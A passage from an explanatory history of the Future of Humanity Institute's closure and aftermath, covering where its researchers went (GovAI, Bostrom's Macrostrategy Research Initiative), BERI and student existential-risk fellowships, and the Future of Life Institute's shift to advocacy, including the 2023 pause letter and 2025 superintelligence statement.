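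The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is evidence against this explanation. It defended longtermism more openly than FHI did and remained at Oxford for 15 months after FHI closed. Ough thought academics could more easily recognize GPI's work as research. He cited GPI as an institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, but its own unexplained closure weakens the comparison. It is not known whether the two decisions had a common cause.

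#### Dislike of the research

An Oxford academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for" FHI. Carla Cremer, who had worked at FHI, thought much of its research was poor and perhaps harmful to the understanding of global risk. She also said Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute in a political environment. One commenter in the online discussion of the closure thought some of FHI's later policy papers were closer to activism than to research and did not belong in a university.

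Opinions like these could have made the faculty less willing to spend time on FHI. They don't explain why the faculty acted in 2020, when FHI had been doing unusual research for 15 years. They may have mattered more once FHI took a lot of work to administer, because a faculty will put up with more paperwork for colleagues whose research it admires.

Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced the Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing, so it evidently did not object to the subject. Ough assumes that the university meant the lab to replace FHI, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The lab had entirely different staff and drew more on classical philosophy. Its creation also raises doubt about the explanation Oxford gave Bostrom, since the faculty took on a new center soon after it reportedly lacked the capacity for FHI.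 However, a new lab may need much less administration.

### What remains undisclosed

Ough's book contains the most important disclosures since his November 2024 article, namely the staff's 2019 list of risks and the plans for the new lab. Both clarify FHI's last years, but neither comes from the people who decided to close it.

No public document establishes why the freeze began, or whether the faculty or the central university imposed it. It is also unclear what the review of FHI's position recommended, and whether anyone seriously considered keeping a smaller institute under another director. Sandberg doesn't say how much of the £13.3 million was left, and no public account explains what happened to the remainder.

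## Where the Future of Humanity Institute's people and projects went

The largest team at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), its AI governance researchers, left the University of Oxford in 2021, three years before the institute closed. They left to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions, and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, about as many as all of FHI had at its peak.

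### The Centre for the Governance of AI

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That is roughly two-thirds of the £13.3 million grant that FHI received in 2018 and never finished spending. GovAI's director promised in the *Annual Report 2024* to create two research teams, one for threat assessment and one for risk management, and to open a new office. A year later, both teams existed and GovAI had moved from Oxford to King's Cross in London.

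Much of GovAI's work is training. In 2025 it received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships and accepted either 74 or 81 fellows (its annual report gives both figures), so at most about one applicant in 220 got a place. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. This doesn't show how much the fellowship helped, since applicants this strong might have found such jobs anyway.

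GovAI listed 28 publications, reports and working papers for 2025, all about AI. Some continue research from FHI's time. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, in an Oxford program connected with FHI, had estimated that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation, a figure Sandberg calls widely cited and misunderstood. In 2025 Benjamin Labaschin, GovAI's Sam Manning and colleagues estimated how much of the work at American companies is exposed to language models. The average was 17% of tasks for the models alone, and 47% if companies partly build them into their software. The newer 47% doesn't confirm the older one because it counts tasks rather than jobs, and someone who gets help with half of her tasks may still have a job.

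FHI had also modeled how competition could push AI developers to neglect safety. GovAI's researchers have found a similar problem in AI companies' safety frameworks, the policies that set limits on acceptable risk. Some frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has already released a comparably dangerous model. If every company has such a clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

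GovAI advises companies on these frameworks and also criticizes them. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, contributed to *Future Proof* and later served as a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models. In 2026 GovAI's website featured work on assessors who examine a company's systems from the inside, and on an "intelligence explosion" that would compress years of progress into months. Bostrom had made the idea of an intelligence explosion famous in *Superintelligence* in 2014.

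### Researchers who left separately

The table shows where some of FHI's other researchers went. The positions come from Ough, GovAI and, for Bostrom, a biography in his *Media resources and contact information*. Ough's information on Sandberg, Leike and Armstrong is from November 2024 and may be out of date.

| Person | Work at FHI | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Founding director | Founder and director of research, Macrostrategy Research Initiative |
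| Toby Ord | Existential risk, ethics | Senior researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| Anders Sandberg | Macrostrategy, human enhancement | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research |
| Jade Leung | AI governance | AI adviser to the British prime minister and chief technology officer of the government's AI Security Institute |
| Jan Leike | Technical AI safety | Anthropic, after leading alignment research at OpenAI |
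| Stuart Armstrong | Technical AI safety | Co-founder and chief mathematician of an AI safety start-up |

Ord stayed closest to FHI's origins by joining AIGI, which is housed in the Oxford Martin School, the funder of FHI's first years. AIGI has since taken a second office in the school, according to its *Autumn Newsletter*. It also shares people with GovAI. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists Robert Trager as AIGI's co-director and GovAI's lead on international governance. Ord sits on GovAI's board with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once managed FHI's dealings with the university, and Jeffrey Ding, who wrote FHI's 2018 report on China's AI capabilities.

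In 2025 Ord published a paper through GovAI on "inference scaling", which means giving a finished model more computing power to work on each question. Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If companies get better results through inference scaling, the amount used in training becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

### Macrostrategy and the timing of superintelligence

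Bostrom's new organization predates FHI's closure. According to *Nick Bostrom’s website now lists him as “Principal Researcher, Macrostrategy Research Initiative”*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, it was registered as a company in August 2023, with Toby Newberry of FHI and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as its director. Oxford ended Bostrom's suspension that month, and the faculty had not yet announced that it would let the remaining contracts expire. He or his colleagues were evidently preparing an alternative, although registering a company costs little and doesn't commit anyone to leaving.

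Bostrom, the initiative's founder, has kept working on macrostrategy. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when humanity should develop superintelligence if only the people alive today count. He compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without a radical medical advance. His models allow for progress in safety research, differences in quality of life, and people caring less about later benefits. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that in many cases the best strategy involves moving quickly.

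A much simpler calculation shows why. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end these deaths. Waiting a year to build it then benefits the people alive today only if the delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by roughly 0.75 percentage points. Safety researchers might achieve that each year for the first few years, but probably not for a century.

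If the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's 2013 calculation count, a delay that leads to 60 million deaths is worthwhile even if it lowers the risk by only 6 × 10^-9. That is about a millionth of the reduction needed if only present people count. A supporter of Bostrom's calculation would therefore accept a very long delay for a small gain in safety.

Bostrom does not claim to have settled which view is right. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted online, he says he had also planned to analyze which timing minimizes existential risk, but left this for future work that "might never get done". In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless counts the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. This is a good objection to using the paper as a recommendation, but it doesn't show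 that the calculation is wrong, and Bostrom himself warns that other factors matter.

Sandberg has continued to study how much an advanced civilization could achieve, which is at the opposite end of macrostrategy. He was about to publish a very long book on the subject, *Grand Futures*, when he joined the Mimir Center.

### Biosecurity and forecasting

Cassidy Nelson, from FHI's biosecurity team, went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In 2020 she and Sandberg had published a model comparing the risk of biological attacks by amateur biologists, disgruntled researchers and governments as technology improved. At GovAI in December 2025, Luca Righetti examined what it would mean for the risk of bioterrorism if an AI system passed a company's tests of dangerous biological knowledge.

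Righetti used historical cases, expert judgments and the frequency of comparable events to estimate how AI might change the risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. He assumed that AI enabled an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of such an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%. Righetti estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085).

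Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work and arrived at similar middle estimates, but all were very uncertain. The 10% is also an assumption, not a measurement of any AI system. The model is mainly useful for converting a test result into an estimated number of deaths, so that people who disagree can say which step they reject.

FHI's surveys of AI experts had already given reason to doubt such answers as forecasts. A 2025 study by Bridget Williams, Righetti and colleagues gave another reason. They asked biologists and experienced forecasters to estimate how improvements in language models would affect the risk of an epidemic. The experts expected some of the relevant abilities to appear only after 2030, but language models already had them. An expert who gets the date wrong may still be right about the danger once an ability exists, so estimates of that danger are probably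 more useful to a government than predictions of when the ability will arrive.

### Technical AI safety and digital minds

The technical AI safety researchers spread out more widely than the governance team, partly because AI companies began to hire for the same work. Those who moved to companies, such as Leike, gained access to the largest models and the computers to run experiments on them, which a philosophy faculty could not provide. However, a company decides what its employees may publish.

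Lewis Hammond, who was at FHI until it closed, led *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report on the dangers of many AI systems interacting. For example, two trading programs might each follow their instructions correctly and still cause a crash by reacting to each other. The report had 44 authors, slightly more people than FHI ever employed at once, and they did not all work for the same employer.

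FHI's last new subject was digital minds, or whether AI systems could have interests of their own, and Robert Long led a program on it. In 2023 he, Patrick Butlin and colleagues proposed investigating whether an AI system is conscious by checking it in detail against each of the best-supported theories from neuroscience. The method can't establish which theory is true, but it replaces arguments about whether a chatbot seems conscious with questions about how it works.

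Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined what would follow if some digital minds did have interests. If a digital mind got a thousand times as much well-being as a person from the same amount of electricity, a government that always sent resources where they did the most good would give it nearly everything and let people go without. Bostrom and Shulman called such minds "super-beneficiaries". Butlin continued the work on consciousness at GPI, another Oxford institute, which closed in July 2025, 15 months after FHI.

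### Whether anything replaced FHI

Sandberg counts many new organizations among FHI's successors but adds that many "are not FHI-like". He advises anyone who wants to start another FHI to let researchers choose their topics, tolerate eccentrics, use short renewable contracts, and keep hierarchy and planning meetings to a minimum. A former member he quotes doubted that this would be enough, because they thought FHI had depended on a few rare people and their intellectual culture. They compared copying its structure to a cargo cult, which imitates the outward form of something without the part that makes it work.

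GovAI meets some of these conditions. Fellows choose their own projects, and Research Scholars, who get one-year posts, have a good deal of freedom, but they all have to work on AI governance. GovAI also has research managers, team leaders, a people operations team and a general counsel, far more structure than Bostrom wanted. It may have learned from FHI, which outgrew its informal structure. GovAI's chief of staff, Georg Arndt, used to be a project manager at FHI.

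The Macrostrategy Research Initiative is closer to FHI's subject matter, and no faculty can tell Bostrom what to study or whom to hire. But he is the sole author of his 2026 paper. At FHI he worked alongside colleagues from several disciplines, and they sometimes produced work that none of them was likely to have done alone.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), which Sandberg wrote with Ord, a philosopher trained in computer science, and Eric Drexler, an engineer, addresses why we see no other civilizations when the galaxy should contain many. Suppose there is an even chance that life starts easily, which would give the galaxy a million civilizations, and an even chance that it starts so rarely that we are alone. The average is about half a million civilizations, which makes the silence look very strange, even though there is a 50% chance that nobody else is there. The paper showed that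 with realistic uncertainty about each step needed for a civilization to arise, an empty galaxy is hard to rule out even on optimistic assumptions.

Many such conversations took place in FHI's old office, which had a central room surrounded by whiteboards. Ough reports that staff used the whiteboards for ideas about AI safety, predictions about interstellar war, and attempts to work out what music would be like in a world with more than one dimension of time. One researcher briefly believed he had solved AI safety in that room. Sandberg recalls that he often didn't reach his desk in the morning because colleagues drew him into a discussion on the way.

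FHI's staff have mostly described the dispersal as a success. In its closing statement, FHI claimed to have inspired a "vibrant ecosystem" of organizations and pointed out that AI companies and government agencies now study questions that were once studied at the margins of one philosophy department. Ord, who posted the statement, was less certain at the farewell gathering in an Oxford pub. He said that perhaps nothing would replace the kind of organization FHI had been, and that perhaps this was all right.

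The optimistic reading is clearly correct for AI governance. GovAI alone now employs as many people as FHI did, and Leung advises the prime minister. Growth like this would have been almost impossible at Oxford under a hiring freeze. FHI had already lost the whiteboard room before it closed, when it moved offices during the pandemic.

The loss is greater for subjects that no company or ministry needs. FHI could pay someone to work on AI and also let them spend some time on extraterrestrial life. Ord, Drexler and Sandberg, who wrote the Fermi paper together, no longer share an employer. Ord works on AI governance, and by late 2024 Drexler did too. Only Sandberg had moved to a center that studies the long-term future.

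## Universities as hosts, and the student groups around them

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could pay people to think about extraterrestrial life because it belonged to a university, which later closed it. A host university lends a center its name and gives it access to students, academic journals and public research grants. In return, the university takes part of the center's income, controls its hiring and expects it not to damage the university's reputation. The two Cambridge centers and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) accepted similar terms.

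### What each side gets

Many public funders give grants only to recognized research institutions, so a university post provides access to money that a small independent group would struggle to get, such as FHI's European Research Council grant. An older center can also support a new one. According to Sandberg, FHI developed within and alongside Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and shared its offices in the early years.

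A university's name matters most to people whose work sounds strange. Sandberg's history of FHI includes a poem about Oxford that Bostrom wrote in 2018. In it, Bostrom complains of "thousand meetings, thousand emails, thousand rules", but he also compares FHI to a superhero whose costume blends in among the academic gowns. He thought that odd people attracted less ridicule in a place that was already odd.

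The university takes a share of a center's grant income, called overhead, to pay for buildings, payroll, accountants and other shared costs. If overhead is 25% of research costs, a gift of $500,000 pays for $400,000 of research and $100,000 of overhead. This may be a fair price, since an independent institute has to pay for its own accountants and offices.

A host university's control over hiring and daily life is harder to value in money. At FHI, this control extended well beyond appointment panels, and in October 2021 regulations stopped staff from using the nap room in their building.

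### Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford compared

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a useful American comparison because Stanford gave it a different role. Three academic programs and the local effective altruism community set it up in 2020, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who teach the Stanford course "Preventing Human Extinction", received $1.5 million over two years from Open Philanthropy. Their plans for the money included fellowships, a speaker series, careers advice and support for faculty, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*.

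The table compares SERI with FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). A dash marks a gap.

| | FHI at Oxford | CSER at Cambridge | SERI at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Faculty of Philosophy | Institute for Technology and Humanity | Center for International Security and Cooperation |
| Who approves posts | The faculty, with outside members on the panels | — | — |
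| Length of contracts | Two or three years, about 30% extended | Fixed terms, including one year for a director in 2024 | Ten weeks for student fellows |
| Overhead | — | — | — |
| Teaching | Not required of researchers | A new master's degree | A course on preventing extinction |
| Status in 2026 | Closed in 2024 | Active | Active |

Teaching a degree may help a center survive because closing the center would then affect students. If Cambridge closed CSER, it would have to make arrangements for the students on the center's master's course. Oxford's philosophy faculty could let FHI's contracts expire without ending a degree. GPI had no degree of its own either, though it ran a predoctoral program and summer fellowships.

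But CSER survived for more than ten years before it offered a master's degree, so teaching can't explain its early survival. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), Cambridge's other center, has taught for longer, but it began with a ten-year grant. A center's prospects may also affect whether it teaches, because a university is more likely to approve a degree at a center it already expects to keep.

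Oxford's second center, GPI, also closed, even though its researchers did conventional academic work and wrote for the journals that other philosophers and economists read.

Both closures were at Oxford and both survivors are at Cambridge, but this is weak evidence that the host university made the difference. If each of the four centers had an even chance of closing, independently of the others, there would be a one-in-eight chance that one university would lose both its centers and the other would lose neither. The Oxford closures were also probably not independent, since both institutes dealt with the same faculty and had offices in the same building, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

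The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) mostly supports students for a summer, so Stanford has never had to approve 40 research posts for it. SERI's survival therefore doesn't show whether an American university would have treated an institute like the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) better than Oxford did.

### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

A research group can avoid some university delays without leaving the university. The nonprofit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) handles purchasing, hiring and payments for university researchers for free. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

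Its director gives examples of its work in a forum post by sawyer (2022), *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* They include paying a monthly software subscription, buying from a supplier the university doesn't use, and hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice. The last of these would go roughly as follows:

1. The research group applies to BERI, which takes on new groups for a trial. BERI invites academics whose research fits its mission to apply.
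2. Once BERI has accepted the group, a researcher who needs an assistant writes to their contact there.
3. BERI signs an agreement with the assistant and pays them, either from its general funds or from a grant that a donor has given it for that group.
4. The assistant works for the researcher. The university does not have to create a post, assemble a panel or add anyone to its payroll.

Some donors fund the same laboratory both through its university and through BERI. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $775,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for the InterACT Lab and $59,400 to BERI for the same lab, so about 7% of the money bypassed the university. BERI also received $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group (Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative Algorithmic Alignment Group*), which is too little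 for a researcher's salary but enough for short contracts and equipment.

BERI has also employed researchers itself. In 2019 it received $705,000 for its work with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, including a year's support for machine-learning researchers on BERI's staff, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*.

This arrangement lets BERI handle small purchases and short jobs quickly, so they don't take up a researcher's week, but it doesn't replace a university. BERI can't award degrees, and a month's contract with it doesn't make anyone a member of Oxford or Berkeley. It also couldn't have renewed the university contracts of FHI's last staff.

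#### Does it make a difference?

In January 2022 BERI surveyed 58 people from its 14 university collaborations, and 28 replied. On average, they said 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of their own time. They thought BERI had made 1% of projects harder.

People who get free help have little reason to complain about it, and the most satisfied may have been the most likely to reply. If BERI made no difference to the projects of the 30 who did not reply, and everyone had the same number of projects, the 35% would fall to 17%. Even that would be a good result for a service that mostly does paperwork. However, one respondent said BERI had made 20% of their projects slower or more difficult. In the written comments, one person thought BERI's advice was usually good but sometimes worse than their own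 intuition. Another lost BERI's support when they left their organization and had to move their project's administration elsewhere.

BERI's director also considered whether researchers on existential risk have unusual trouble with universities because they attempt "crazy non-publishable things". He doubted that people working on poverty or animal welfare avoided such problems, though he knew less about their fields. If he is right, much of FHI's trouble with purchases and contracts was ordinary university bureaucracy, which could have arisen whether or not Oxford's philosophers disliked its research.

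#### Growth and current work

BERI's spending rose from $2.4 million in 2021 to $7.0 million in 2023, according to Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which reproduces BERI's tax filings. In 2023 it spent $3.7 million, more than half the total, on MATS, a ten-week program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and about $2.5 million on university collaborations.

By the start of 2024, BERI was working with 37 university groups, and its full-time core staff had doubled to two (BERI (2024)). Its 2023 tax return shows 30 employees, so most of them must have worked on particular projects. The employees included Tony Barrett, co-founder of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), and the two directors of MATS.

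In 2024 BERI spent $7.6 million. Siviq lists $1.5 million of this as a grant to MATS Research, which by then was a separate legal entity, and $250,000 as a grant to Stanford. BERI's income that year was $5.8 million, so it had to use reserves.

BERI's donors also fund many of the centers. By July 2022, Jaan Tallinn had given it more than $7 million and Open Philanthropy more than $3.3 million. A group that uses BERI to avoid its university's rules may therefore become more dependent on these two donors.

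On its 2026 website, BERI reports more than 150 collaborations and over $33 million in program spending since 2017. Besides helping university groups, it now offers fiscal sponsorship, which GCRI gets from another charity. BERI handles payroll, grants and legal compliance for the projects it supports, and describes its current focus as existential risk and AI safety.

### Summer programs for students

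FHI started its two-year program for young researchers partly because it was dissatisfied with its job applicants. Sandberg recalls that many seemed too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. Student programs try to reach people before they specialize.

#### Stanford

SERI planned to fund 10 to 20 undergraduate projects in its first summer with stipends of $7,500 each, or at most $150,000 in total. In March 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $210,000 for the program's stipends, enough for 28 at the 2020 rate. The money went through BERI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

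The format has stayed much the same. Fellows work full-time for ten weeks on a research project and get weekly advice from a mentor, who may be a professor, postdoctoral researcher or someone from industry (SERI). They also attend talks and discussion groups. In its advice to applicants, SERI asks for a credible way the project could reduce a global risk, "potentially just a little", and warns that someone has probably studied their topic before.

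The program has become more local. The 2022 fellowship took place in Berkeley and covered AI, biosecurity, nuclear risk and climate change (SERI (2022)). By 2025 only Stanford students could apply. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* describes the summer 2026 projects as research on existential risks in general, so the theme remains broad. The listing shows 164 active applications. If SERI still funded no more than 20 projects, at most about one in eight applicants would have got a place.

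#### Cambridge

Students and academics at Cambridge set up the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative in 2021. It offered a paid ten-week fellowship and had received nearly $750,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative*. That December, nandini (2022) announced in *Announcing ERA* that the fellowship would become a separate nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), but that fellows would still come to Cambridge.

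More than 60 people had completed the ERA fellowship by the end of summer 2023 (nandini, 2023, *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*). They worked on AI, biosecurity, climate change, nuclear war and other topics. EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance* puts Open Philanthropy's support at about $1.75 million by December 2023, or up to $29,000 per fellow. The true cost per fellow was probably lower because some of that money may have been for the following summer.

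By 2024 ERA had dropped the broad theme and was calling the program ERA:AI. In 2023 it had offered fellows the chance to research "existential risks to human civilisation". Its 2025 call used almost the same sentence but replaced those words with "risks from frontier AI".

For summer 2026, ERA offered fully funded ten-week fellowships in AI governance, technical AI governance or technical AI safety. It also planned a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity. A student worried about engineered viruses could still apply, but one who wanted to study volcanoes or nuclear winter no longer had an obvious fellowship to apply for.

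#### Chicago

The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), formerly the Chicago School of Existential Risk, also runs a ten-week summer fellowship. Open Philanthropy gave it $285,000 in 2023 and $301,800 in 2024 (Open Philanthropy's *University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program 2024*). In 2025, fellows could choose between $7,500 with free campus housing and meals, and $9,500 without them (University of Chicago).

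The 2025 support totaled $380,800. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* states that $244,728 went to the university and the rest to BERI. More than a third of the money therefore went through an outside nonprofit, though the fellowship took place on campus.

XLab wants to expand beyond its summer program. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended a $380,000 grant for a postdoctoral fellowship, undergraduate courses and the summer program. FLI's *The University of Chicago* (2023) gives the long-term aim as a minor in existential risk studies, taught where faculty members also have active research groups. Unlike FHI, which began with researchers and added students later, XLab is starting with students. Its teaching gives the university a reason to keep it before it asks for permanent research posts.

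The fellowship's subject has also narrowed. In 2024 it covered AI, natural and engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, and pressures such as migration caused by climate change (University of Chicago's *Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2024 Summer Research Fellowship*), and the 2025 list was the same. By 2026 fellows had to work on AI safety, nuclear security or both, according to *Summer Research Fellowship (2026)*. A post advertising it, *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, mentions only AI safety in its title.

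The 2025 grant came from a call for projects to help people address risks from transformative AI, and the narrower fellowship followed a year later. The timing is consistent with a program adapting to its funder, but students had also become much more interested in AI, and XLab kept nuclear security as a topic.

### What fellows do afterwards

In 2024 ERA quoted two former fellows on its website. One had gone on to a technology and security fellowship at RAND and said that ERA "significantly fast-tracked my path into AI governance". The other was at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. Both moved into relevant work, but ERA chose whom to quote, and two out of more than 60 fellows are little evidence of what the rest went on to do.

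Even a complete count of former fellows' jobs would not show how much a fellowship helped, because the program may have selected people who were already likely to enter the field. In a hypothetical program with 500 applicants for 20 places, 100 applicants already have a 60% chance of eventually working in the field, and the other 400 have a 5% chance. If the program takes 20 people from the first group and does nothing to help them, about 12 of them, or 60%, will still enter the field, compared with 16% of all applicants. Comparing those rates would make it appear that the fellowship had almost quadrupled its fellows' chances.

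Fast growth in applications makes this worse. In 2024 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as an FHI team, reported that applications to its main fellowship had grown more than a hundredfold in three years (GovAI). With more applicants to choose from, GovAI could pick stronger fellows, who could get better jobs each year even if the training stayed the same. GovAI's 60% job figure is therefore also limited as evidence that the training works, though it is much better evidence than a few quotations.

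A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, or assign places by lottery among applicants the selectors can't rank. The groups would have to be large. If a fellowship raised its fellows' chances of entering the field from 60% to 75%, a summer's intake of 20 would add about three people to the field, and two groups of 20 often differ by that much through luck. Ten summers would add about 30, which would be hard to explain by luck.

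Fellowships can also be useful to people who leave the field. A student who spends ten weeks on pandemic preparedness and finds she dislikes research has avoided years in the wrong job. She would still count as a failure if the fellowship were judged by how many of its alumni work on existential risk.

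## The Future of Life Institute's turn to campaigning, 2021 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has no host university to approve its hiring or worry about its reputation, and after Vitalik Buterin's gift in 2021 it no longer had to please other donors every year. It used this freedom to become an advocacy organization. In 2015, FLI had asked computer scientists to do more research on AI safety. In 2025, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which several of those scientists' employers were trying to build.

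### Staff, spending and self-description

In its early years FLI called itself a volunteer-run research and outreach organization. By November 2026 it had more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe and called itself "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank" in a note attached to Kleinman's *Statement* (2026). Both superlatives are doubtful, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute dates from 2000 and the Centre for the Governance of AI had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025.

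Calling FLI a think tank also leaves out much of what it does. In 2025 it spent more on marketing and communications than on payroll, and more than five times its payroll on grants to other charities. Its senior staff include a head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, and a chief government affairs officer, Jason Van Beek, who used to advise the Republican senator John Thune. In 2026 FLI opened an online hub on AI lawsuits, filed a brief in the *New York Times*' case against OpenAI and visited Pope Leo XIV, according to its newsletter archive.

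FLI's leaders still write long analyses, but the institute now also promotes them to the public. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argued for closing "the gates to AGI and superintelligence" and building more limited AI tools instead. FLI then offered more than $100,000 in prizes for digital media that would bring his ideas to a wider audience. It also adapts its arguments to its readers. Its proposals for President Trump's AI Action Plan included protecting the presidency from loss of control over AI and promoting AI systems free of "ideological or social agendas".

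### The grant offer to a Swedish newspaper's foundation

In January 2023 the Swedish anti-racist magazine *Expo* reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation connected with *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right online newspaper. Max Tegmark, then FLI's president, replied that FLI had learned of the newspaper's positions only during checks after making the offer, and had then withdrawn it. FLI never paid the money.

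FLI's checks did work in the end, but they should have come before the offer. *Nya Dagbladet* published its articles openly, and Tegmark grew up in Sweden, so somebody at FLI could have read them first. FLI lost no money, but the mistake gave critics a reason to question its judgment two months before its best-known campaign.

### The six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If the companies did not agree to it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

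During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside experts would check that everyone followed them. The signatories also wanted governments to set up regulators, track large collections of computing power, require labels on AI-generated material and make developers liable for harm. They didn't ask anyone to stop AI research in general or to withdraw existing products.

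The case for a joint pause is that no laboratory falls behind if all of them stop. This works only if each laboratory can verify that the others have stopped, and the letter did not explain how they could. It also did not say how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", which a developer may not know until training is over.

A short pause could also make the jump to the next model larger. Suppose that every six months companies train a new model with twice the computing power of the last. If they skipped one model, they would train the next with four times the computing power of the last, and safety researchers would have had no intermediate model to study. The pause is worthwhile in this case only if researchers learn more from six months of preparation than they would have learned from that model.

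#### Signatures and forgeries

The letter's early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. In the first days, anyone could enter a name in the online form, and pranksters added the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the published list. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had to explain that he had not signed the letter and disagreed with it. FLI then held back new names until its staff could check them.

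The forged signatures made the list less reliable as evidence of expert support, though they don't affect the argument for a pause. Readers who can't judge the technical claims may be persuaded by experts' signatures, so a false name misleads them directly. FLI had run petitions since 2015 and had the money to check prominent names before publishing them.

#### Critics on several sides

The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied within days that the letter distracted from harm companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's writing and pictures without permission, and concentrating power among a few people. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds made the products look more capable than they were. They wanted laws forcing companies to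 disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their systems produced.

Tegmark told Reuters that citing someone for one sentence did not imply that the person endorsed the rest of the letter. He also thought people should take both present and future risks seriously. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control of civilization. But its central request, a six-month halt to training larger models, fits the fear of future systems much better than concern about present harms. A halt would have done nothing for an artist whose pictures were already in the training data, or for someone wrongly refused a loan by existing software.

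LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng thought the fear was exaggerated and that a halt would delay useful technology. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little. He called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs.

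#### What followed

No major laboratory announced a pause. Musk had registered an AI company, xAI, in the same month he signed, and he introduced it publicly in July. His signature was therefore weak evidence that he would slow his own work, and it let critics suggest that some supporters only wanted time to catch up with OpenAI.

Governments did begin to take more interest. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act asked for a world summit on advanced AI. They referred to FLI's letter, rejecting some of its language as alarmist but agreeing with its core message. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and in November Britain held such a summit at Bletchley Park. The European lawmakers had evidently read the letter, but FLI's influence on the order and the summit is much harder to separate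 from that of ChatGPT, which more than a hundred million people had tried by then.

The letter failed as a proposal, though it probably helped make the subject respectable in politics. FLI has since treated political attention as worth pursuing for its own sake.

### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 FLI released the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

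| | March 2023 letter | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | Until both conditions are met |
| Condition for resuming | None, though companies were to agree on safety rules meanwhile | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
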